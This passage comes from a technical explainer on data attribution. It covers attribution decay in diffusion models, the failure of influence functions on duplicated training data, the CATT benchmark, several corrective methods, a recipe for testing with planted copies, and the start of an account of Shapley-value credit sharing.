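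For this to work, switching off one unit's components must not remove any other unit completely. Dai and Gifford ensure this by giving each unit a different codeword, a string of 0s and 1s in which a 1 in position k means that component k trains on the unit, and every codeword has the same number of 1s. With four components there are six codewords with two 1s: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. To remove the unit with codeword 1100, they switch off components 1 and 2. Each of the other five codewords has a 1 in position 3 or 4, so every other unit still has at least one active component that trained on it. This always works because if two different codewords have the same number of 1s, each has a 1 somewhere that the other has a 0.

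The number of possible codewords grows very quickly with the number of components. Four components can distinguish six units, and 22 can distinguish up to 705,432, whereas leave-one-out retraining would need a separate model for every unit. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used ensembles of 22 or 24 components.

Ablation removes all influence of the chosen unit, but it also changes the influence of many other units, because the components it switches off were trained on them too. In the four-component example, it switches off half the model. The 2024 study compared ablation with retraining on a set of 384 small images, which required 385 retrained models. For each of 1,024 generated images, the researchers listed the eight most similar training images and the eight whose removal changed the output most. The two lists had at least one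 image in common for 272 generated images under ablation and 283 under retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The two methods therefore behave similarly on average, but the comparison does not show that they would pick out the same training images for a given output, since they work on different models.

### How attribution declines with the size of the training data

To test a generated image, Dai and Gifford remove each unit in turn and generate the image again, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. The *counterfactual radius* of the image is the largest change that any single removal causes:

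CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, y₋ᵢ),

where y is the original image, y₋ᵢ is the image generated without unit i and d is a measure of distance. A small radius means that the model would have produced nearly the same image without any one of the units. They measured distance both by comparing pixels and by comparing embeddings from OpenCLIP, a model that places images with similar content close together.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, and calculated the average radius (CR) of 25 to 100 generated images from each. The radius fell as the training data grew, roughly following a power law, CR ≈ c/nᵃ, where n is the number of training images and c and a are positive constants. The fit was better for pixel distances (R² = 0.85) than for OpenCLIP distances (R² = 0.59). They call the decline *attribution decay*.

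In 16 of the ensembles, each image was its own unit. In six, trained on photographs of people, a unit was all the images of one person, and in two, a unit was all the works by one artist. For all three kinds of unit, the radius was significantly smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest. The evidence on artists is the weakest because two ensembles cannot establish a trend. One trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000, apparently from a different collection, so the training sets may differ in more than size.

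To check that ablation had not caused the decline, Dai and Gifford retrained an ordinary diffusion model on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time. This took 1,282 models, including one trained on each full set. The radius was again significantly smaller for the larger set. The decline also appeared in models that generate images from text prompts, and when models trained on small and large datasets made the same number of passes through their data.

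The *fixed-proportion* control tests whether removing one image matters less in a larger training set simply because it is a smaller share of the data, one in 162,770 rather than one in 256. The researchers divided a collection of handwritten digits at random into 96 units and enlarged the training set from 256 to 8,192 images without changing the number of units. Each removal therefore took away the same share of the data, about three images from the smaller set and about 85 from the larger one. The radius still fell significantly, so the shrinking share cannot be the whole explanation. However, because the division was random, removing a unit would leave plenty of similar digits in the other 95. Units made up of similar images might have given a different result.

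A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible for ordinary images, because small fluctuations in the calculation slightly change some pixels. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits made only of black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated images, 14 (about 0.4%) had a radius of zero, meaning that no single removal changed any pixel. This shows that such images exist, but not that they are common. In the other experiments, an "unattributable" image is one with a small radius, and the study sets no fixed cutoff. The word "often" in the paper's title relies on this looser definition.

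### When the most similar image made no difference

A quicker way to attribute a generated picture is to find the training image that most resembles it. Dai and Gifford tested this method by removing the unit containing the matched image and generating the picture again. If the new picture still resembles the removed image more than any other training image, the match cannot have depended on training on that unit, so they count the attribution as false.

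They also had to allow for random fluctuations, which can change the closest match even if the removed image had no effect. Let p₁ be the proportion of pictures that keep the same match after the removal of the matched unit, and p₂ the proportion that keep it after the removal of some other unit at random. If random changes of match are independent of whether the attribution was correct, then p₁ is approximately p₂ times the probability of a false attribution. The *false attribution rate* is therefore

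FAR = p₁ / p₂.

If, for example, 60% of matches survived the removal of the matched unit and 80% survived a random removal, the rate would be 75%.

The rate rose with the size of the training data, almost without interruption in two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on pictures of clothing. A model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Without Campin's works, the model generated a clearly different picture. A model trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left the generated picture largely unchanged.

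This test counts a match as false when the output doesn't depend on the matched unit. Suppose two units contain the same photograph and a model reproduces it. Removing either unit alone would change little, so the test would probably count a match to either one as false, even though the picture came from the photograph. A high false attribution rate is therefore good evidence against inferring dependence from similarity, but it doesn't show that the similarity is coincidental.

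### Whether redundancy explains the decline

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because a large training set repeats the features a model needs across many units. If so, they add, deduplication may make outputs easier to attribute, and the decline should also appear in other kinds of model. They tested none of this. All their experiments varied the amount of data, which usually changes both the number of images and the amount of repetition.

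*Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes that a data point's influence generally declines as the training set grows. In its formula, the expected contribution of a point z to a training set of size k is about c(z)/k^α(z), which shrinks towards zero as k increases. The constants c and α differ from point to point. The formula does not explain the decline, which might be due to redundancy if the other points already contain the same information.

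Separating the effects of repetition and training-set size would require varying them independently. The experiment by Meeus and colleagues comes close. Duplicated records had much lower self-influence than unique records in the same training sets, so the difference cannot be due to size. However, this result concerns a model's loss on its own training records, not the new images it generates.

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, varied repetition more systematically on a much simpler task. They created artificial datasets for predicting a number from six features, with 90 families of similar points and 160 isolated points. They removed one point, retrained the model and measured the model's error on the missing point as a fraction of its ordinary test error. The median fraction was 0.326 when the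 point had no relatives in the data, 0.041 when one relative remained and 0.020 when fifteen remained. Most of the reduction in error came from the first relative. Larger families also made the datasets larger, but the error was always higher for isolated points than for family members, which suggests that similar data made much of the difference.

Together these results make redundancy a plausible cause of attribution decay, but it is more doubtful that deduplication would fix it. Deduplication removes copies, but two different handwritten sevens can teach a model the same strokes. In text, Kazdan and colleagues found that capable models respond similarly to documents with the same meaning and different wording. Deduplication would probably make it easier to trace an output that depends on one much-repeated picture, and help less with outputs built from common features. A direct test would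 compare the counterfactual radii of models trained on equally large image sets with and without near-duplicates, but no one seems to have published one.

### What single removals leave out

Dai and Gifford removed only one unit at a time. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) quotes Dai as reasoning that a piece of data didn't affect an output if the output stays the same without it. By that reasoning, A, B and C had no effect in the four-source example, even though their group effect was 60. A small radius shows only that no single unit was necessary. The output may still have depended on the units together, which matters for the legal conclusions Dai and Gifford draw.

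Dai and Gifford accept part of this in their 2026 paper. They state that their findings do not rule out attribution to groups, and observe that every image would be attributable if the whole training set were treated as one unit. They leave open whether an intermediate grouping would also avoid the decline. They argue that it would have to be coarser than the works of one person or artist, but they did not consider groups that cut across artists, such as all the training pictures that show the same subject in the same way.

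Their results are also averages, so an individual image can remain attributable even when a model has trained on a vast dataset. They cite earlier work in which commercial-scale image models produced near-identical copies of training images at a rate of about one in a million. But a near-identical copy need not have a large radius. If the original appeared in several units, the model might still reproduce it after any one of them was removed, just as the model in Meeus and colleagues' experiment reproduced duplicated answers that had low self-influence.

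### Evidence from language models

Dai and Gifford studied only diffusion models. According to MIT's account, whether the decline occurs in large language models is an open question, and no one appears to have replicated the study on them by early December 2026. Zhang and colleagues found that near-duplicates lower self-influence, which is consistent with such a decline, but they did not examine whether a single document's influence on generated text falls as the training set grows.

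In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues varied redundancy in a language model more directly than any other study has. They fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on invented facts, teaching each fact in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. To test whether attribution methods could find those documents, they counted how many of a fact's N documents were among a method's N highest-scoring ones. TRAK found about 90% of the documents when each fact had one, and less than 10% when each had 50. Over the same range, EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%.

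Yu and colleagues did not remove the documents and retrain the model, so their result is not the decline that Dai and Gifford measured. Both methods instead estimate influence from gradients, which takes little compute, and they can fail even when the documents matter. Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the scoring, which averages over a whole document and so dilutes the effect of the few words that state the fact. After they changed the scoring, one simple method recovered every relevant document in a test with 50 documents per fact. The low scores therefore came largely from the estimator and do not show that the model had stopped depending on the documents.

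Experiments that remove groups of passages and retrain the model find clear effects. Li and colleagues ranked the 232,585 passages in their full collection by estimated influence on each of ten test texts. Removing the 128 highest-ranked passages for a text, less than 0.1% of the collection, raised the model's perplexity on that text by about 0.9 on average. Perplexity measures prediction error and grows with the loss. Removing the top 1% raised it by about 2.9, and removing the top quarter raised it by about 13. Models with fewer passages also trained for fewer steps, which could have contributed to the increase. But removing the lowest-ranked quarter cut the number of steps equally and lowered perplexity by about 4, so the choice of passages must have mattered. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports similar results for 15 grammatical phenomena. In all 75 comparisons, removing influential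 groups of indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random groups of equal size.

Group removal has limits too. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that removing documents relevant to a fact makes a language model less likely to learn it but does not always prevent learning. The search may have missed a copy, or the model may have learned the fact from data that never states it.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found strong evidence of this second kind. They trained models on chess games in which no check ever occurred, then tested them on positions with the king in check. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the player's move first in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games, but they were much worse at recognising which replies were legal. In a related experiment, a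 model's training games included checks, but it received no training on the replies. It gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

The models also learned the missing skill quickly. When Marosi and Antal restored the training on replies to check, the models reached a set level of competence with less than 1% of the data that a new model would have needed, or 3–7.5% counting the steps to restart training. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one, so the models had already learned something specific to chess from the other positions. A seven-billion-parameter model likewise regained a programming language after researchers had filtered out 97% of the documents about it. The group effect of all the data about a skill can therefore be smaller than what those data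 would teach a new model, because the rest of the corpus partly replaces them.

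## Reading influence functions when the data contain copies

An influence function estimates each source's leave-one-out effect from the finished model, without retraining. If the estimate is accurate, a source whose content also appears elsewhere scores close to zero, just as it would under retraining. Investigators often add up the scores of several documents to estimate their combined effect, but when the documents are copies, the sum can miss nearly all of the group's effect.

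### From a small change in weight to a score

Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the total loss

J(θ) = ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ),

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i. The gradient of J is zero at the minimum, since otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. Now raise the weight of example i from 1 to 1 + ε, where ε is tiny. The new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

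Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ/dε) + gᵢ = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂, which measures how strongly and in which direction the example pulls on the parameters. H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is high, the same pull moves the parameters less.

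Deleting the example lowers its weight by 1, so ε = −1. If the parameters kept moving at their initial rate all the way, deletion would shift them by H⁻¹gᵢ. For a measure of behaviour f, the estimated effect of deletion is then

∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

When f is the loss on a test question, a positive score means that the example helped, because deleting it would raise the loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the opposite sign because it describes adding weight to an example.

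The Hessian H of a model with p parameters has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For a billion parameters, that means 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. Zhu and Cangelosi describe two methods that avoid storing or inverting the full matrix. LiSSA approximates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient through repeated small corrections, often thousands. EK-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately, using two much smaller matrices. Both usually add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, because in practice training rarely stops exactly at a minimum and the Hessian may have no usable inverse.

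TRAK simplifies the model as well as the curvature. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into three steps: replacing the network with a linear approximation around θ̂, compressing the gradients by random projection, and applying a formula for leaving one example out. The paper proves that, for models with fewer parameters than training examples, the approximation and the compression can both introduce large errors. TRAK's exact ranking is therefore unreliable, although it still separates examples with large influence from those with small. This guarantee helps little with copies, because the true leave-one-out influence of each copy is small.

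### Ten copies of one point

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the problem. It predicts θx for an input x, and its training data are m copies of the point x = 1, y = 1. Ridge regression fits the model with a penalty that pulls θ towards zero, so the total loss is

J(θ) = (m/2)(1 − θ)² + (λ/2)θ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ̂ = m/(m + λ), which is also the prediction at x = 1. The remaining error on each copy is 1 − θ̂ = λ/(m + λ), and each copy's gradient has the same size. The curvature is m + λ, because every copy contributes 1 and the penalty contributes λ. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives the estimated fall in the prediction from deleting one copy:

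λ/(m + λ)².

Deleting all m copies leaves only the penalty, so the prediction falls to zero and the true group effect is m/(m + λ). The m separate scores add up to mλ/(m + λ)², which is λ/(m + λ) of the group effect. With λ = 1, they add up to 1/(m + 1) of it.

| Copies | True group effect | Estimated effect of one copy | Sum of the estimates | Sum as a share of the group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
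| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.0083 | 0.083 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 1% |

As the number of copies grows, the model's behaviour depends more on them, but the sum of their influence scores shrinks. An investigator who adds up the scores would wrongly conclude that a hundred copies matter less than one.

### Why the sum is too small

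Part of the reason is that the model fits the copies well. With one copy the remaining error is 0.5, and with ten it is 0.091, so each copy's gradient is much smaller. In an extreme example from Yang and colleagues, a model fits three neighbouring points, and its curve passes exactly through one of them. Deleting that point and retraining gives the same curve. The point's gradient is zero, so its influence score is zero for every test question, including one right beside it.

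The copies also add curvature, which rises from 2 with one copy to 11 with ten. Removing one copy moves the parameter very little because the remaining copies keep it near its original value.

Both effects also occur in exact leave-one-out deletion, so they account for only a small error in the individual scores. The exact effect of deleting one of ten copies is 0.0091, and the influence function gives 0.0083. The estimate is slightly low because the formula uses the curvature computed with the deleted copy still included.

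Most of the shortfall comes from adding the scores. Ten exact leave-one-out effects of 0.0091 sum to 0.091, a tenth of the group effect of 0.909. Adding them is correct only if deleting one copy has the same effect whether or not the others remain. Here, deleting the first of the ten lowers the prediction by 0.0091, while deleting the last one left lowers it by 0.5. Estimating the single deletions more accurately would therefore still leave the sum far too low.

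This also explains why a hundred sources of a common fact can each rank below one source of a rarer, less important fact. Guu and colleagues say this happens because influence functions split the credit evenly among redundant examples. In the ridge model, the copies do get equal scores, but each score is far below an equal share. A hundred copies together produce 0.990, so an equal share would be 0.0099, while each copy scores 0.0001.

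Suppose the rare fact has its own parameter, appears once and has a target of 0.1 instead of 1. Deleting it changes a prediction by 0.05, about a twentieth of the change from deleting all hundred copies. Its influence score is 0.025, about 250 times the score of any one copy and more than the copies' scores combined. A ranking by influence would therefore put the rare fact first, whether the copies' scores are listed separately or added together.

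In *Simfluence*, Guu and colleagues replaced the single score with a simulator of the training run. It predicts the loss on one test example after each training step as

L(t) = αL(t−1) + β,

where α and β depend on the examples used at that step. Because α multiplies the current loss, the simulator can represent partial overlap between examples. When fine-tuning language models, its predictions of final losses had about twice the rank correlation of earlier methods. But it needs records from previous training runs, with 20 to 60 training steps per example in the reported experiments, and a separate simulator for every test example.

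Deleting documents can have little effect because the data are redundant or because the influence scores are poor. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small language model toxic. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Other toxic documents may have kept the model toxic, but the scores were also poor, because high scores went to ordinary function words and stray tokens in harmless text as well as to toxic passages. Penalising selected tokens, about 2% of the total, reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

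### The CATT benchmark

Deciding between these explanations requires data in which every copy is known. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), which Yu and colleagues released in October 2026, provides such data. They taught invented facts to a language model, Qwen3.5-4B. In one task, each fact concerns a made-up function that returns the same made-up value for every input. The names and values are new entries in the model's vocabulary, so the model can learn them only from the fine-tuning documents.

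Another language model wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, reference pages and annotated test files. The test questions used a phrasing and a range of inputs that never appeared in these documents. In a second task, the invented facts were rules for sending objects to one of two queues based on a property, such as whether a suitcase is torn.

On the made-up functions, TRAK's recall (the share of a fact's N documents that appear in the method's top N) fell steeply as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, and EK-FAC's fell less. Every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35 on that task, and no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. Picking at random from the documents about 50 facts would give a recall of 0.02.

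Adding more documents per fact also enlarged the collection, but changing the number of facts affected recall less, so size alone probably doesn't explain the decline. Adding irrelevant one-line documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, did well throughout because each function has a distinctive name. The documents that the gradient-based methods missed therefore clearly contained the evidence.

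Averaging a score over a whole document dilutes the few tokens that state the fact. When Yu and colleagues split the scores by token, they found that the usual training loss makes this worse. Cross-entropy, the loss for predicting a token to which the model gives probability p, is −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size:

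gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds.

If the model predicts a token with 99% probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient, so the tokens that state a well-learned fact can contribute almost nothing to the score. The factor 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability, plays the same role as the remaining error in the ridge model. Repeating a fact in many documents probably makes this factor smaller.

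Yu and colleagues changed the method by calculating document scores from log-odds gradients and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Grad-Dot is a simple method that multiplies the gradients of the question and the document without using curvature. Its recall with 50 documents per fact and distracting documents was as follows.

| Gradient | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
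|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together work much better than either alone. They raised recall by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points across all tasks and settings, depending on the method. In one example from the sorting task, cross-entropy gave its highest scores to the names of objects and ranked a relevant document 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds moved the highest scores to the words that stated the outcome, and the document rose to 12th.

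Finding the right documents is only a proxy for finding the ones that caused the behaviour, so Yu and colleagues also ran a deletion test on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark for tracing facts to training text. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured its factual accuracy. At the largest number of removals, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's standard scores and by 40% with log-odds. Using log-odds and keeping only the top tokens increased the fall from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot. Most of the improvement came from the change of loss, since keeping only the top tokens changed the fall by at most six points in this test. The best number of tokens to keep also varied between tasks, and a developer without known answers has no obvious way to choose it.

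### Better retrieval does not divide the credit

A recall of 1.00 means that the 50 relevant documents fill the first 50 places. Recall does not depend on their order within those places or on the size of their scores. The same result could come from crediting all 50 documents equally or from giving all the credit to the one published first.

Switching to log-odds also changes what the score estimates. Deriving the leave-one-out effect requires the gradient of the training loss, which for language models is cross-entropy. Removing the factor 1 − p better indicates which documents point towards the answer, but a high score no longer implies that deleting the document would change much, and with 49 others left it probably wouldn't.

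Making the same change in the ridge model means ignoring the remaining error and dividing 1 by the curvature. Each of the ten copies then scores 1/11, and the scores sum to 0.909, exactly the group effect. This match depends on the copies being the only data and having a target of 1, but it suggests why log-odds scores can be better for estimating the effect of removing a group, even though they are worse for a single document. The ten scores are equal because the ten points are identical, so they are not evidence about whether the sources deserve equal credit.

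Log-odds scores will also vary when documents express the same content in different words. A document that states a fact directly may score higher than one that mentions it in passing, although either could have taught it to the model. Dividing the group's value among its documents requires a separate rule, such as the Shapley value.

### Updating the curvature

Some methods estimate the group effect directly. A Newton step starts from θ̂ and uses the gradient and curvature of the remaining data to estimate where the new minimum lies. If an investigator deletes a set T, the estimated parameters are

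θ̂ + H₋ₜ⁻¹ (sum of gᵢ over T),

where H₋ₜ is the Hessian without the deleted examples. Adding up influence scores gives the same expression with the original H in place of H₋ₜ.

This one replacement fixes the ridge case. Deleting k of the m copies leaves a curvature of m − k + λ, so the Newton estimate of the fall in the prediction is

kλ / [(m + λ)(m − k + λ)].

The true fall is m/(m + λ) − (m − k)/(m − k + λ), which gives the same expression when put over a common denominator. If all ten of ten copies are removed and λ = 1, their gradients add up to 0.909 in size. Dividing by the original curvature of 11 gives 0.083, while dividing by the remaining curvature of 1 gives the correct 0.909. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic in the parameters, as it is here.

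An influence function can reuse one inverse Hessian for every set of deleted examples, but a Newton step needs an updated inverse for each set, so developers rarely use Newton steps on large models. A Newton step also loses accuracy when the loss is not quadratic, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. For logistic regression with n random examples and d features, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the Newton step's average error for deleting k random examples scales roughly as kd/n². They find that the step approximates retraining much better than an influence function does when d is far larger than k. Their theorem does not cover a set of copies, because it assumes the examples are independent.

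A Newton step can also fail if the model fits the copies almost perfectly and nothing else constrains the relevant parameters. If λ is zero in the ridge example, both the gradient and the remaining curvature are zero, so the step divides zero by zero. Damping makes the step computable, but the estimate may be very wrong. With ten copies, a true penalty of 0.01 and additional damping of 0.1, the Newton estimate of the group effect is about 0.09, while the true value is 0.999.

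*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction that takes less computation. The method calculates a Newton step for deleting each example alone, then adds the results. For linear and logistic regression, this only requires dividing each influence score by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, or its share of the curvature in its own direction. The extra computing time was negligible in the paper's experiments, but the method still requires inverting the original Hessian.

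Tests of the rescaled estimates used logistic regression on fixed features from images, sound recordings and emails, with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples deleted. Some deleted sets were random and others were clusters of similar examples. The rescaled estimates were close to the effects measured by retraining in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. For images of cats and dogs, ordinary influence functions also ranked the sets' effects in the wrong order.

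For copies, however, rescaling corrects only a small part of the error. Each of ten copies has a leverage of 1/11, so its score rises from 0.0083 to the exact value of 0.0091, and the sum rises from 0.083 to 0.091. The accuracy theorem assumes that different examples overlap very little, so it limits the size of the deleted set. In the ridge example with ten copies, the limit is five.

The later of the two papers also multiplies the total by n/(n − k) to correct for the general loss of curvature when k of n examples are deleted. In tests on artificial data and film reviews, this made the method about as accurate as a Newton step for random deletions. But the factor depends only on the fraction of examples deleted, so for ten copies among a thousand documents it is only 1.01, even though those copies supply nearly all the curvature in their own direction.

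### Choosing a set jointly

Picking the examples with the highest individual scores can fill a set of important examples with near-duplicates. An alternative is to choose the set jointly, judging each new example by what it adds to those already chosen. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) do this in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* by measuring how much a set reduces uncertainty about a prediction.

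They approximate the trained network by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a variance as well as a value. The *information loss* of a set is how much removing it increases the prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If removal changes the variance from v to v′, the loss is ½ ln(v′/v) nats.

In a Bayesian version of the ridge example, suppose the prediction has a variance of 1 before training and each observation has a noise variance of 1. After m copies, the variance of the prediction is 1/(m + 1). Removing one of ten copies loses ½ ln(11/10), or 0.048 nats, of information about the prediction, and removing all ten loses ½ ln 11, or 1.20 nats. Adding up the losses from removing each copy alone would give only 0.48 nats. The criterion applies directly to a set, so it can score the whole group without summing scores for individual copies.

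Tailor and colleagues cannot search every possible set, so they build sets greedily, adding one example at a time. For large datasets they recommend a related criterion, *information gain*, which starts with no data and measures how much a set would reduce uncertainty by itself. In the ridge example, the first copy lowers the variance from 1 to 0.5, and the second lowers it only to 0.33. A different example that addresses the remaining uncertainty may be a better choice than a third copy. For information gain, the greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least about 63% of the best possible value. It has no such guarantee for information loss, because removing the first of ten copies has almost no effect and the benefit comes only when later copies are removed.

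A varied set of documents helps explain a prediction to a reader, who gains little from seeing the same document ten times. It can be a poor choice for deletion, because removing only those documents may leave most of the copies in the training data.

The assumed noise variance controls this trade-off. When it is very large, each copy provides so little information that the second adds almost as much as the first, and the criterion approaches a sum of separate scores. The criterion therefore tends to group copies together when the variance is high and avoid them when it is low. Tailor and colleagues chose the variance by testing values from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ on separate data, so a user who wants the whole group of copies should tune it for that purpose.

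One of their experiments is close to a test with planted copies. They put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 50 training images in each of ten classes and relabelled those images as the next class. The model learned to make the same mistake on images with the pattern. They then used each method to look for the 50 images responsible for a given mistake. Information loss found all of them and information gain found 97%, but EK-FAC found only 6% and TRAK about 1%. EK-FAC often ranked one of the images near the top but missed most of the rest. Comparing the network's internal features, without estimating influence, found 98.5%.

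In a deletion test, the researchers removed the sets each method selected and retrained the model to see whether correct predictions became wrong. The information criteria did best on a clothing image dataset. TRAK came close to them on CIFAR-10, and EK-FAC was stronger at small deletions on a language task.

They also chose small training sets from CIFAR-10. Training on 500 images chosen by information gain gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random selection and 15.7% for the images TRAK scored highest. Much of TRAK's poor result came from choosing too many images of some classes, so the result is only partly evidence about near-duplicates.

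Preparation requires one pass over the training data, which takes roughly as much compute as one training epoch, and storage for a compressed gradient of every example. The researchers designed the method to work with a search database but did not build the full system, and they did not test it on a large language model. The scores have no sign, so they do not show whether an example supports or opposes a prediction.

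### Changing labels instead of removing examples

Deleting an example removes only the information it doesn't share with other examples. Yang and colleagues' method, Integrated Influence, therefore changes the labels of all the examples together instead of deleting any, so that no copy is left unchanged to make up for the others.

The method starts from a baseline dataset with the same inputs as the real one but labels that carry little information about the test question. To make these labels, the researchers briefly train the model to do worse on the question while trying to preserve its other behaviour, then record its predictions on the training inputs. They move the labels in steps from the baseline back to their true values. At each step they estimate how much the change in each example's label affects the test result, and they add up these effects for each example over all the steps.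 In the exact version, the contributions of all the examples sum to the total difference in the test result between the baseline and the real dataset.

The ridge model makes the role of the baseline easy to see. If every copy has a baseline label of b, its contribution to the prediction is

(1 − b)/(m + λ).

With ten copies, λ = 1 and a baseline label b = 0, each copy contributes 0.091 and the total is 0.909. An ordinary influence function is the special case in which the baseline label is the model's own prediction, here 10/11. Each copy then contributes only 0.0083. Influence functions give well-fitted examples such low scores because the model's prediction is already almost identical to the true label.

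The method gives each example a single score that combines its unique and shared information. The total also depends on the baseline. With b = 0.5, the ten copies would account for only half of the prediction. In a dispute over payment, the parties would have to agree on the baseline before they could agree on the scores.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on small problems. They measured the rank correlation between predicted losses and the actual losses of models trained on random subsets, where 1 would be a perfect score. On an artificial regression task with noisy training data and cleaner test data, the correlation was 0.768, against 0.423 for influence functions. On 5,000 images of handwritten digits it was only 0.164, although the next-best method reached 0.138. None of these tests varied the number of copies, so the support for the method's advantage on redundant data is only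 theoretical. The method also takes more computation than an ordinary influence function, because it needs a new baseline for each test example and estimates of gradients and curvature at several points along the path.

### Checking a method with planted copies

A developer can test how an attribution method handles copies by adding some to the training data and comparing the score it gives them as a group with the known effect of removing them. The CATT recipe is a practical starting point.

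1. Invent several dozen facts that the model could not learn anywhere else, and check that an untrained or base model cannot answer questions about them.
2. Put different facts in 1, 3, 10 and 30 documents. Use exact copies for some facts and paraphrases for others, and word the test questions differently from all of them.
3. Train the model and check that it has learned the facts. Yu and colleagues left out the sorting rules with one document each because models trained on them performed near chance, which made their attribution scores uninformative.
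4. Train two control models, each without the documents for a different half of the facts. Replace the missing documents with unrelated text of the same length, and repeat all the runs with several random seeds.
5. Compare each fact's summed scores with the difference in behaviour between the full model and the control that never saw the fact.

Using invented facts reduces the amount of retraining. With a real fact, an investigator could never be certain of having removed every copy, and each group would need its own retrained model. Here two control models are enough to measure the group effects of all the facts, because each fact is completely absent from the training data of one of them. Each control still learns the general form of the questions from the half of the facts it was trained on.

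The scores and the retraining results must refer to the same measure of behaviour, such as the loss on a question. Some methods produce scores on an arbitrary scale, so the important result is how the ratio of summed score to group effect changes with the number of copies. A roughly constant ratio means one correction factor may be enough. If the ratio falls steadily, as in the ridge example, where it drops from 50% for one copy to 9% for ten, the scores of copies cannot be added.

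The developer should also check each method's recall, the share of the planted documents it finds. A method with high recall is still useful for searching even if its ratio falls, as long as someone then measures the group's effect by removing the documents and retraining. If recall stays high for exact copies but drops for paraphrases, even that measurement will be too low, because some of the group will still be in the training data.

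The planted documents should resemble the real ones in length and wording, and enter training at the same stage. A method that passes a test on a model fine-tuned on ten short tutorials may still fail on a news report that appeared thousands of times in a model's original training data.

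## Dividing credit with the Shapley value and its relatives

Removing A, B and C together shows that their shared fact is worth 60, but no removal experiment can determine how much of the 60 each source should get. That requires a rule, and the best-known rules come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share what they earn together. Here the players are the sources, and what they earn is the utility of the trained model.

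### The Shapley value and its axioms

Suppose the sources join the training data one at a time, and each is credited with the utility it adds. The credit then depends on the order. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle that is worth nothing until it is complete. Whoever places the last piece would collect the full value, so everyone would have a reason to hide a piece. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each contributor's added value over all possible orders. In the puzzle, each piece comes last equally often, so each earns the same share.

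For n sources, the Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [V(P ∪ {i}) − V(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orderings and P is the set of sources that come before i in the ordering. Collecting the orderings with the same P gives an equivalent formula,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where the sum runs over every selection S of the other sources. The weight in front is the fraction of orderings in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

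The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the utility of the full data minus the utility of having no data.
- Symmetry: two sources that add the same amount to every selection get equal shares.
- Null player: a source that adds nothing to any selection gets nothing.
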